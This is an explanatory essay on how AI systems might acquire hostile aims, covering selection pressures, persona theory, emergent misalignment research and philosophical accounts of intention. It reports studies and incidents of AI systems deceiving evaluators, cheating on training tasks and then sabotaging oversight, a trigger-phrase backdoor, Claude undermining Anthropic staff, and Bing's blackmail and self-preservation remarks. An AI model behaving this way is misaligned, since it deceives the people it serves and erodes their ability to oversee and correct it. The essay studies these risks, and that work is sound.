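A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do as well as on its own fitness. Suppose one line triples in the first generation and then stays level, while another stays level in the first generation and then doubles in each of the next nine. After ten generations, the first line has grown threefold and the second 512-fold. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent.

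In this model, fitness can fall towards zero if every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself. Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability of starting a line of descendants just like itself. He calls the second assumption η-locking, where η is that probability. It allows a good design to persist even while other descendants change.

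A system can have high fitness without benefiting humans. If fitness depends partly on ability and partly on deceiving evaluators, selection favours both. For example, an honest system might score 10 for ability, while a slightly less able one scores 9 and gains 2 more points by misleading its evaluators. If computing power is allotted by total score, the second system gets more. Harris suggests allotting resources by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. But a task chosen because it is easy to score may leave out much of what people care about.

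This is a problem for the idea of breeding AI for docility, because humans control reproduction throughout the model and still select for deception. However, the proof assumes that deception is advantageous and does not show how often it would be. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs cannot change how they design descendants in response to what humans or other systems do. We can therefore learn little from it about alliances, threats or fights.

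An AI system that directed its own evolution could avoid blind selection and still end up with aims that nobody chose, because it might judge its variants by the wrong standard. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares ordinary selection with two faster processes. In the first, individuals also pass on what they have learned. In the second, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. The second process adapts fastest when learning works well enough. But if the test rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants produces that behaviour sooner, while the measured scores keep improving. Selection on real outcomes may eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

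### A market that selected for wrong answers

Most of this debate is theoretical, but in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a population of AI agents that evolved. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In every round, they had to solve the same arithmetic problem, multiplying five-digit numbers and subtracting the results.

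Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token (a word or word fragment) it wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, there was no money, and the researchers removed two randomly chosen agents each round. They ran each condition ten times.

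| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although it never penalised a correct answer. An average agent initially lost about 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth. Agents whose prompts led to shorter answers lasted longer and left more descendants. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. The model does this kind of arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82.

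Rewriting the prompts is unlikely to have caused the collapse. In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy tended to rise, though not by a statistically significant amount, and ended far higher than in the market that charged for tokens. The agents also had no memory, received no feedback and did not know the payment rules, so they could not have been trying to cheat the market.

This is good evidence that selection can produce a harmful trait that nobody asked for or rewarded. But it does not show selection for dominance, because the trait that spread was a tendency to write less. The agents could not take anything from one another, interfere with a rival's work or resist removal, so a wish to dominate could not have helped them. The experiment was also designed around two traits already known to be linked, so it does not show how often such links occur in real markets.

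Pilgrim and colleagues describe two other experiments, in which agents could affect one another. In a bidding contest run by Ying and colleagues, agents rewrote their own instructions and won more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. In a giving game run by Vallinder and Hughes, the most successful agents passed on advice to new ones. Cooperation grew over ten generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined among those based on GPT-4o, so the same competitive rules can have opposite effects on different models. To test for dominance, researchers would need to let agents block or coerce their rivals in a market and measure whether those that did left more descendants.

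### When harming a rival pays

Selection can sometimes favour spite, which means harming another while also harming oneself. A spiteful animal attacks even when there is nothing to win, unlike an animal in the Hawk-Dove game, which fights for a prize. Spite can spread only when success is relative, so that an individual does better if the others do worse.

Suppose *N* rivals compete and selection favours whoever does better than the average of the others. One of them pays a cost *c* to inflict a harm *h* on a single rival. Its own result falls by *c*, and the average result of the other *N* − 1 falls by *h*/(*N* − 1). The attack therefore pays if

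*h*/(*N* − 1) > *c*

If an attack takes *h* = 8 from its target and *c* = 1 from the attacker, an attacker in a group of five lowers the others' average by 8/4 = 2, which is more than it loses, and comes out ahead. In a group of 20, it lowers their average by only 8/19, or about 0.42, and falls behind. The two losses are equal in a group of nine. In larger groups, most of the benefit goes to bystanders, who gain from a weakened competitor without losing anything themselves.

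If each attacker picks its victim at random, the same inequality determines whether attackers do better on average than peaceful rivals, however many attackers there are. Among five rivals, spite would therefore spread until all of them were spiteful. Each would then lose 1 by attacking and on average 8 by being attacked, leaving everyone 9 worse off than in a peaceful group. An attack that harmed every rival, such as corrupting data they all relied on, would give the attacker an advantage whenever each rival lost more than the attacker did, even in a large group.

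Spite brings no advantage when systems are judged against a fixed standard. If a company keeps every system that earns more than it costs to run, a system gains nothing by making another one fail. But if the company keeps only the best of five, a system can improve its chances by weakening the other four. Developers can create the same incentive in training if they score agents by rank instead of by how well each does its own task.

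The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group studying how advanced AI could lead to conflict and large-scale suffering, has examined spite as a possible goal of AI systems. In *Making AIs Less Likely to Be Spiteful* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton define spite as wanting to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. They think reducing spite would make destructive conflict between AI systems less likely, and might help even if developers fail to give a system the goals they intended.

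Their definition requires a final goal, but the inequality only describes behaviour. An agent trained in a contest might hurt its rivals only because that improves its rank, and stop when rank no longer matters. Another agent, which training had led to want its rivals to lose, might go on harming them after the contest. Selection during training would not separate the two, because both would have done equally well.

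## The view that language models take it over from human writing

Training on human writing, like training through contests, might give a model hostile aims. A language model learns to continue human writing before it attempts any task, and to predict the next line of a tyrant's speech, it has to represent what tyrants want and how they talk. Some researchers think a model could come to act like a tyrant simply because it has learned to imitate one.

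### Characters learned from text

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave an early and influential account of this view. It starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. To turn the model into a chatbot, engineers put a hidden passage before the user's first message, describing a helpful assistant and giving some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script as that character would. The user's messages also become part of the script, so they can change the character in ways its designers never intended. The model may play a rejected lover if the conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, or a machine that attacks humans to protect itself if the conversation resembles a film about a threatened computer.

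In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened to blackmail them and claimed to be in love. It told one user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such remarks to the training text, in which nearly every character who says "I" is a mortal human with a vulnerable body.

Shanahan and colleagues also argue that a base model does not commit to one character. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, tries to guess it in twenty questions, and gives up. The chatbot will name an object that fits all its earlier answers. But if the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it had not settled on an object at the start. In the same way, a conversation gradually narrows the range of characters the model might be playing. They conclude that it is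 "role-play all the way down", with no hidden schemer choosing the roles. They don't find this very comforting, because a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while playing a part. They were also unsure how far the account would apply after reinforcement learning.

### How later training selects a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extend the idea to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that a model learns many personas from human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. A persona is a character, with its typical aims and manner, that a model can produce and sustain. They suggest asking of each training example what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the assistant more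 like that character.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model starts out treating its assistant as almost certainly competent and honest. Training then rewards it for writing a program with a security hole and not warning the user. A competent, honest programmer would do that 1% of the time, a careless one 30% and a malicious one 60%. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each character by how often that character would do this, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the model's probabilities follow this rule, they change as follows.

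| Character | Before training | After one flawed program | After two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent and honest | 98% | 52% | 2% |
| Careless | 1% | 16% | 20% |
| Malicious | 1% | 32% | 78% |

If the user had asked for a program with a security hole, all three characters would be about equally likely to write one, so the probabilities would hardly change. Marks and colleagues think real training partly resembles this kind of updating, but they do not think the evidence supports treating it as only that.

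One of their examples shows a model drawing on stories about AI. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the goal probably came from writing about Bostrom's well-known paperclip example. The answer shows where the model finds material for a character with a secret goal, but it doesn't show that the model had such a goal before they asked, because the researchers had already supplied the idea.

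In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the same idea to criticise the argument that machines will seek power because power is useful. He writes that this argument wrongly assumes a model will pursue a single narrow goal, whereas real models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from text. He still thinks models could be dangerous. Stories about rebellious AI might shape what a model expects of itself. A model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they would achieve by being one.

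In this last possibility, domination is a final goal, which the argument from usefulness gives no reason to expect. Amodei presents these possibilities as things that could go wrong and rejects the claim that any of them is inevitable.

### Training on flawed code

The most striking evidence for this view comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow, flawed task.

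*Nature* published the study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The effect also appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba.

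In controls run by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code did not produce the hostile answers. Neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for instance to teach a class on computer security. The code in that control was equally flawed, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The effect depended on whether writing the code suggested bad intentions, as the persona account predicts. In a further test, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and behaved almost normally otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have missed the problem.

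Researchers at OpenAI found that a model can become broadly misaligned without being trained on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers on the same subjects did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones, partly because models trained on absurd errors more often gave joking answers, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.

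Their measure was fairly strict. It counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control humans, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not answers that only expressed a wish for more power. However, some of the 44 test questions invited villainous answers, such as one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The results show that the training changed how a model responds to such questions, but they don't show how often it would turn hostile in ordinary use.

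Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for bad answers instead of giving it wrong answers to copy. The model again became broadly misaligned. They take this as a sign that the training draws on something the model already contains. In their private reasoning before answering, these models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

### The villain inside the network

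Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the activity before and after the harmful training. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active. They then used steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes, to find the ten with the most control over misalignment.

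The feature with the most control over the misalignment was one the researchers named "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In ordinary text, the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning activated a kind of character the model had learned from human writing, because changing the feature changed the behaviour.

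Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four smaller models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They trained each model on subtly harmful answers in one of three fields, then asked it each of eight open-ended questions 30 times. The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent.

| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
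| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 25% | 27% |

After training on good answers in the same fields, no model gave more than about one misaligned answer in 240. Steering could have a larger effect than the harmful training. In Gemma 3, strengthening one feature that normally responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode made 62% of the model's answers misaligned.

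Most of the features behind the misalignment involved gaining power and control and treating ethics as an obstacle, but they produced different characters. One feature in Gemma 2 led the model to declare "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Another produced rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and a third produced speeches meant to stir up crowds. Weakening the megalomaniac feature brought misalignment close to 1% in models trained on each of the three fields. But weakening some of the other features that could make a model hostile did little to help one that was already hostile, so more than one kind of character can be responsible for the misalignment.

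Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains, domination and characters who do harm. Training a model on these documents did not reliably make it hostile, as the persona account might lead one to expect. Training on questions and answers that another AI model had written from the same material did change behaviour. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

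These results are evidence against the simplest version of the view, that training on text about villains makes a model villainous. A model may learn the character from stories but begin to answer as that character only after training on answers that fit it. Some feature of AI-written prose may also explain the difference, and the experiment could not fully separate these two explanations.

The model's earlier training also seems to matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the harmful fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This held even for activity in the version that had only learned to continue text. The result fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out existing tendencies, though it does not show that those tendencies are personas.

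### Models that learned to cheat

Developers do not normally train models on deliberately harmful answers, so these experiments might have little to do with ordinary training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a more realistic study in late 2025. They trained a model on programming tasks like those the company uses, some of which the model could pass by cheating. As Amodei describes it, they told Claude not to cheat, but it learned to cheat anyway and then began to behave destructively in other ways.

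Claude cheated on training tasks after being told not to, and destructive behaviour followed. Amodei says that Claude "decided" it must be a bad person. A more cautious description, based on the persona account, is that a dishonest character would cheat after being told not to, so rewarding the cheating strengthens that character. The researchers solved the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand their training tasks. It still cheated, but the destructive behaviour no longer followed. A simple theory that bad acts create bad habits would not predict this, because the acts were the same.

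OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not broad misalignment. The two companies used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say how often ordinary training would produce a generally hostile persona. OpenAI's result also shows that a model can start to undermine the people supervising it without sounding hostile.

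### Changing what the text says about AI

If models learn how an AI behaves from stories about AI, changing the stories should change how the models behave. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding descriptions of AI to the text from which models first learn. After later training turned the models into assistants, those that had seen more descriptions of harmful AI behaved worse, and those that had seen more descriptions of good AI behaved better. This is the most direct support for the claim that writing about AI influences what AI does.

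Earlier experiments help explain how description alone could have this effect. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that the model itself adds certain notes to its code only when it is being tested. It then began to add the notes when it was told, or could work out, that it was in a test.

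Tice's result seems to conflict with the finding that human-written stories about villains don't reliably make models hostile. Descriptions of AI may have more effect because they concern the role the model will later play, unlike stories about human warlords. Timing may also matter, since Tice and colleagues changed the text from which a model first learns, while Vetter and colleagues gave text to finished assistants, whose character was already well established. Comparing both kinds of text at both stages could show which difference matters.

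Descriptions of AI in training text can affect how a model behaves, which gives developers a reason to write better role models. Anthropic has trained models on stories about AI that behaves admirably. It also wrote a constitution for Claude, a long statement of values and character, which Amodei describes as another attempt to supply a good example. Developers could also remove stories about rebellious AI from the training text. But a model that knew nothing about rebellion might be worse at recognising it, and later training could still reward such behaviour.

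### Whether human text mostly teaches decency

Heylighen draws a more hopeful conclusion from the fact that models learn from people. Nobody can give a machine a complete list of human values, because most of them are implicit. Someone buying a chair may consider its price, comfort, looks and effect on the environment, and still reject it for a reason he couldn't have listed beforehand. But Heylighen believes that language models pick up human values along with their knowledge, which would make such a list unnecessary. He adds that models can imitate human moral judgements very accurately from a description of the situation.

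Some of the experiments support him. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley's questions before the harmful training. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% on their measure because of failures in a few narrow areas, such as how it answered a vulnerable user, but it was not generally hostile. They also found that training on about 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment from a model that had become misaligned through insecure code. If human text mainly taught cruelty, a decent assistant should be harder to produce and to restore.

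However, all these models had already been trained to act as helpful assistants, so human text alone cannot explain their good behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in that training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

A model plays a character that suits the situation, not the average of all the characters it has read about, so it may also matter little that most human writing is decent. If the situation suggests an AI whose owners are about to shut it down, the most relevant texts include a lot of science fiction, and in much of it the machine fights back. A model that knows human values will not necessarily act on them either, since it also needs that knowledge to play a convincing villain.

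Moral values can even motivate harm. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil. Claude then deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees, apparently on the principle that one should resist evil people. Many humans have killed because they thought they ought to, and a model that learned its values from human text could learn that pattern too.

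### A stable aim or a manner of speaking

A model that generates text saying AI should enslave humans may be pursuing that outcome, or it may only be imitating a villain. Several reasons suggest it is imitating. The models in these experiments usually gave harmless answers to the same questions, and even the worst model that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned gave misaligned answers only 35% of the time. When steering made Gemma 3 propose cruel plans, its output sometimes described them as hypothetical. A model that really planned to enslave humans would also have a good reason to hide it.

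The quick recovery after retraining on 200 harmless examples supports the same view, but retraining may only make the villainous character less likely to appear. Wang and colleagues could make the original, well-behaved GPT-4o misaligned by strengthening a single feature, so a model can still be capable of playing a villain when it is behaving well.

Tests of what a model does would be more informative than tests of what it says. If it had a stable aim, it should work towards the same outcome in separate conversations, even when the requests were worded differently and didn't hint at villainy. It should try another way if the first were blocked, and give up some reward on its present task to get closer to that outcome. If it were only talking in a certain way, its apparent goal should change with the script, as the chatbot's object did in the game of twenty questions. Researchers could also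 weaken a persona feature while an agent was working and see whether it abandoned the plan or only changed how it talked about it.

Even these tests might miss an aim that belonged to the model rather than to the persona. Marks and colleagues describe a range of opinions about whether the model has aims of its own. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, the model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the persona but has no aims of its own. In between, the model might have a simple mechanism that switches between personas to achieve an aim that none of them has, such as keeping the user talking.

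Claude models provide some evidence on each side. When they continue text that is not a conversation, they usually write what a base model would, with no sign of an agenda. But in one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tossed a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a dice problem, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to supply the user's next word. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model averaged about even odds. The assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote as the user. This preference was a decent one, but a hostile preference might affect such text in the same way.

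A hostile persona could be dangerous even if it were temporary. A language model tends to stay in character, and a model working as an agent keeps reading the record of its own actions. If that record starts to look like someone seizing control, the most natural continuation may be more of the same, and the agent could stay in the role until its task ends.

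## Whether a machine can be said to intend anything

An agent that stays in the role of a conqueror until its task ends will behave much as a conqueror would. Philosophers disagree about whether behaving this way is enough for it to intend conquest. Some think intention is a pattern in behaviour, some think it is a kind of plan, and some think only a living thing can have it.

A single case helps to compare these answers. Several AI agents share a computer, and a program scores their work. One agent deletes a rival's files, and its score rises. The record of its commands fits at least three stories:

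- The agent deletes the files as a means. The program ranks the agents against one another, and the rival can't finish without its files.
- The deletion is a side effect. The program scores each agent only on its own task, and this agent has run out of disk space. It clears a shared folder full of old data, which also holds a few small files of the rival's, and then has room to finish.
- The deletion is the agent's final aim. It wants the rival's work gone and doesn't care about the score, which rises only because the program ranks the agents.

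### Intention as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was built to do, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this when they expect a chess computer not to take a knight because doing so would lose a rook.

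Dennett claimed that if we can predict a system's behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, it really has them, because there is nothing more to having them. This seems too generous, since we could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it wants to. Dennett answered that this tells us nothing we didn't already know. A thermostat is a harder case, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so its states are hardly about heat. If it could also see people shivering, buy fuel and work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, it would be suited to few other jobs, and we would have more reason to say that it had beliefs about heat.

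Another objection is that intention would then depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance to predict us. Dennett replied that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order the same shares through countless different movements of the fingers and voice, and the market will react the same way to all of them. How well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though people can choose whether to take it.

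On this account, the agent intended to stop its rival if describing it that way predicts its other behavior. Suppose the rival restores its files from a backup. An agent that wants to win the ranking should attack again, while one that only needed disk space should ignore the restored files unless they take up space it needs. If the agent behaves like a saboteur only when the task is worded in a certain way, the description is true only under those conditions.

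### Intention as a plan

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. A woman may want a holiday in Rome more than anything else and still be undecided about going. Once she intends to go on Friday, she stops weighing whether to go, looks for a flight and turns down a dinner invitation at home. She fills in the details of her plan as she goes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, Bratman held that intentions control conduct, tend to persist without being reconsidered and serve as starting points for reasoning about how to carry them out. Deciding in advance helps people coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

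If the agent plans to stop its rival, it has to work out which files matter, how to get permission to delete them and whether there are backups. It also has a reason to reject steps that conflict with the plan, such as fixing a bug that is holding the rival back. An agent that plans only to free disk space has none of these problems. If its clean-up command missed the rival's files, it would not go back for them.

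Many AI agents write out a plan and reread it at each step, so the plan can function as an intention in Bratman's sense. But the written plan may not guide the agent's actions. Researchers could test this by changing the plan halfway through and checking whether the agent's actions change with it.

The lack of a plan is weaker evidence against intent. People can wave an arm intentionally without planning to, and Bratman's critics ask why all intentional action should involve an intention if intentions are plans. An agent might delete the files in one unplanned step and still do it in order to win.

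### Borrowed intentions and living bodies

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. The word covers beliefs as well as intentions, since a belief that it is raining is about the weather. John Searle argued that computers have no intentionality of their own. In his view, a computer's symbols, like those on a map, refer to things only because people use them that way.

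In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined sitting in a closed room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. Chinese speakers who passed questions under the door might take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he would not understand a word. He thought a computer running a program was in the same position. Some critics replied that he and the rulebook together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand. The answers can't settle the argument, because they would be the same whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese.

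On Searle's view, any purpose behind the deletion comes from the people who built or used the agent. That works well if a customer told the agent to sabotage the rival, but if nobody wanted the files deleted, there is no human intention to supply the purpose. Someone who accepts Searle's view would then have to say that the agent only behaved as if it wanted to win, and would still need that description to explain why it chose those files.

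Other critics think intention requires a living body, or something organised like one. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues, much as Heylighen does, that a system can care about something only if it has to keep itself going and might fail. He contrasts language models with an imaginary robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise but overheats if it practises too much. Such a robot would have a stake in what it did and might ask to put off a task until tomorrow.

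The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton takes the opposite view in the same article, making the familiar argument that an agent must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The article rejects this, arguing that survival would have to come first for a being that really cared. But Hinton's argument doesn't require that kind of caring. Di Paolo gives a good reason to doubt that present agents mind being switched off, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an agent could delete files to win.

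### The definitions in symbols

Some computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it. Two of the best-developed attempts are *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). Both start from the idea that an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow if she would stop watering them once they were certain to grow without it.

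Let *U*(*a*) be the value the agent expects from action *a*, given its own beliefs and preferences. In the simplest case, it intended the outcome *o* of doing *a* if there was an alternative action *a*′ for which

*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a*′, with *o* secured)

Suppose the agent in each of the three stories values what it wants at 10, and the time and effort of deleting the files subtract 1. Deleting them is then always worth 9. The table compares this with the value of leaving the files alone when something else secures one of the outcomes.

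| Why the agent deletes the files | Value of deleting | Value of not deleting if the files vanish anyway | Value of not deleting if the score rises anyway | The deletion is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To win the ranking | 9 | 10 | 10 | an intended means |
| To free disk space for its own task | 9 | 0 | 10 | a side effect |
| To destroy the rival's work | 9 | 10 | 0 | the final aim |

Suppose three agents each delete a rival's files. If the files had vanished by themselves, the agent that needs disk space would still have to clear the folder, so it did not intend to delete the rival's files. The other two agents would have nothing left to do, so they did intend to delete them. If the score were already secure, the agent that wants to win would leave the files alone, while the other would still delete them.

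Small changes to the facts can change whether the deletion was intended. If the rival's files had filled the disk, deleting them would have been an intended means of making room, even though the agent had nothing against the rival. If the agent had mistaken the files for its own old data, it would not have intended to delete the rival's files, because the definitions depend on what the agent believes.

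The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true. The simple test therefore implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would make him stop if all of them were secured. An agent intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* by doing *a* if *O* is part of a set *O*′ for which

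*U*(*a*) ≤ max *U*(*a*′, with *O*′ as *a* would have left it)

and no smaller part of *O*′ meets the condition. The maximum is over a chosen set of alternatives, and that choice matters. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intended both results. Compared with another job at the same pay, he intended only to impress her.

This formula identifies what an agent was trying to affect, but not which result it was trying to get. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count as intended only the best result the agent thought possible.

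Ward and colleagues show that this can go wrong. Imagine a program that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest reward, though it cannot make him fall asleep. On the earlier definition, the program intends him to watch only when he is asleep. Ward and colleagues replace single actions with a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation, and compare it with an alternative policy π̂:

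E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with the outcomes *Y* fixed in circumstances *w* as π would have made them]

E is the expected value. Both *Y* and *w* must be as small as possible, which excludes anything that would have happened whatever the agent did. An agent therefore can't intend a result it believes it can't influence.

Neither definition specifies how finely to divide up events. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track where hitting one man will stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the bystander intended to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model treats them as a single event, he intended the death. The definitions make the problem of closeness exact, but the modeller still has to decide where one event ends and another begins. Someone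 would likewise have to decide whether deleting the rival's files and ruining its work are one event or two.

### Testing for intent from the outside

Nobody can determine the value a language model places on each outcome by looking inside it, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with their definition of intent for an agent that always chooses the best policy, however its surroundings change, and switches policies only when it gains by switching.

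They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the right-hand end, so the aim of collecting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

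Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped when the user said the word unprompted, but kept hinting when the user said "apple". In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana", as an agent would if it intended the first word as a means to the second.

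Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was, or put more weight on avoiding harm. In a conversation, an experimenter can secure an outcome only by adding words, and those words may also affect the model's response in other ways.

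The test is also very broad. Even a thermostat passes, because it turns the boiler off if somebody else warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept this and think the label "intent" fits better the more rationally a system behaves over a wide range of changes, which brings them close to Dennett's view. To test the agent that deleted the files, researchers could vary the task so that the rival's files are already gone, the top score is guaranteed or there is plenty of disk space. They would need to run each version many times, because a language model's behaviour can vary from run to run.

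### The dispute over anthropomorphism

People easily see intentions that aren't there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. In the 1960s, users credited the chatbot ELIZA with understanding, although it followed simple rules. Language models converse far better than ELIZA did, so people are more likely to make the same mistake with them.

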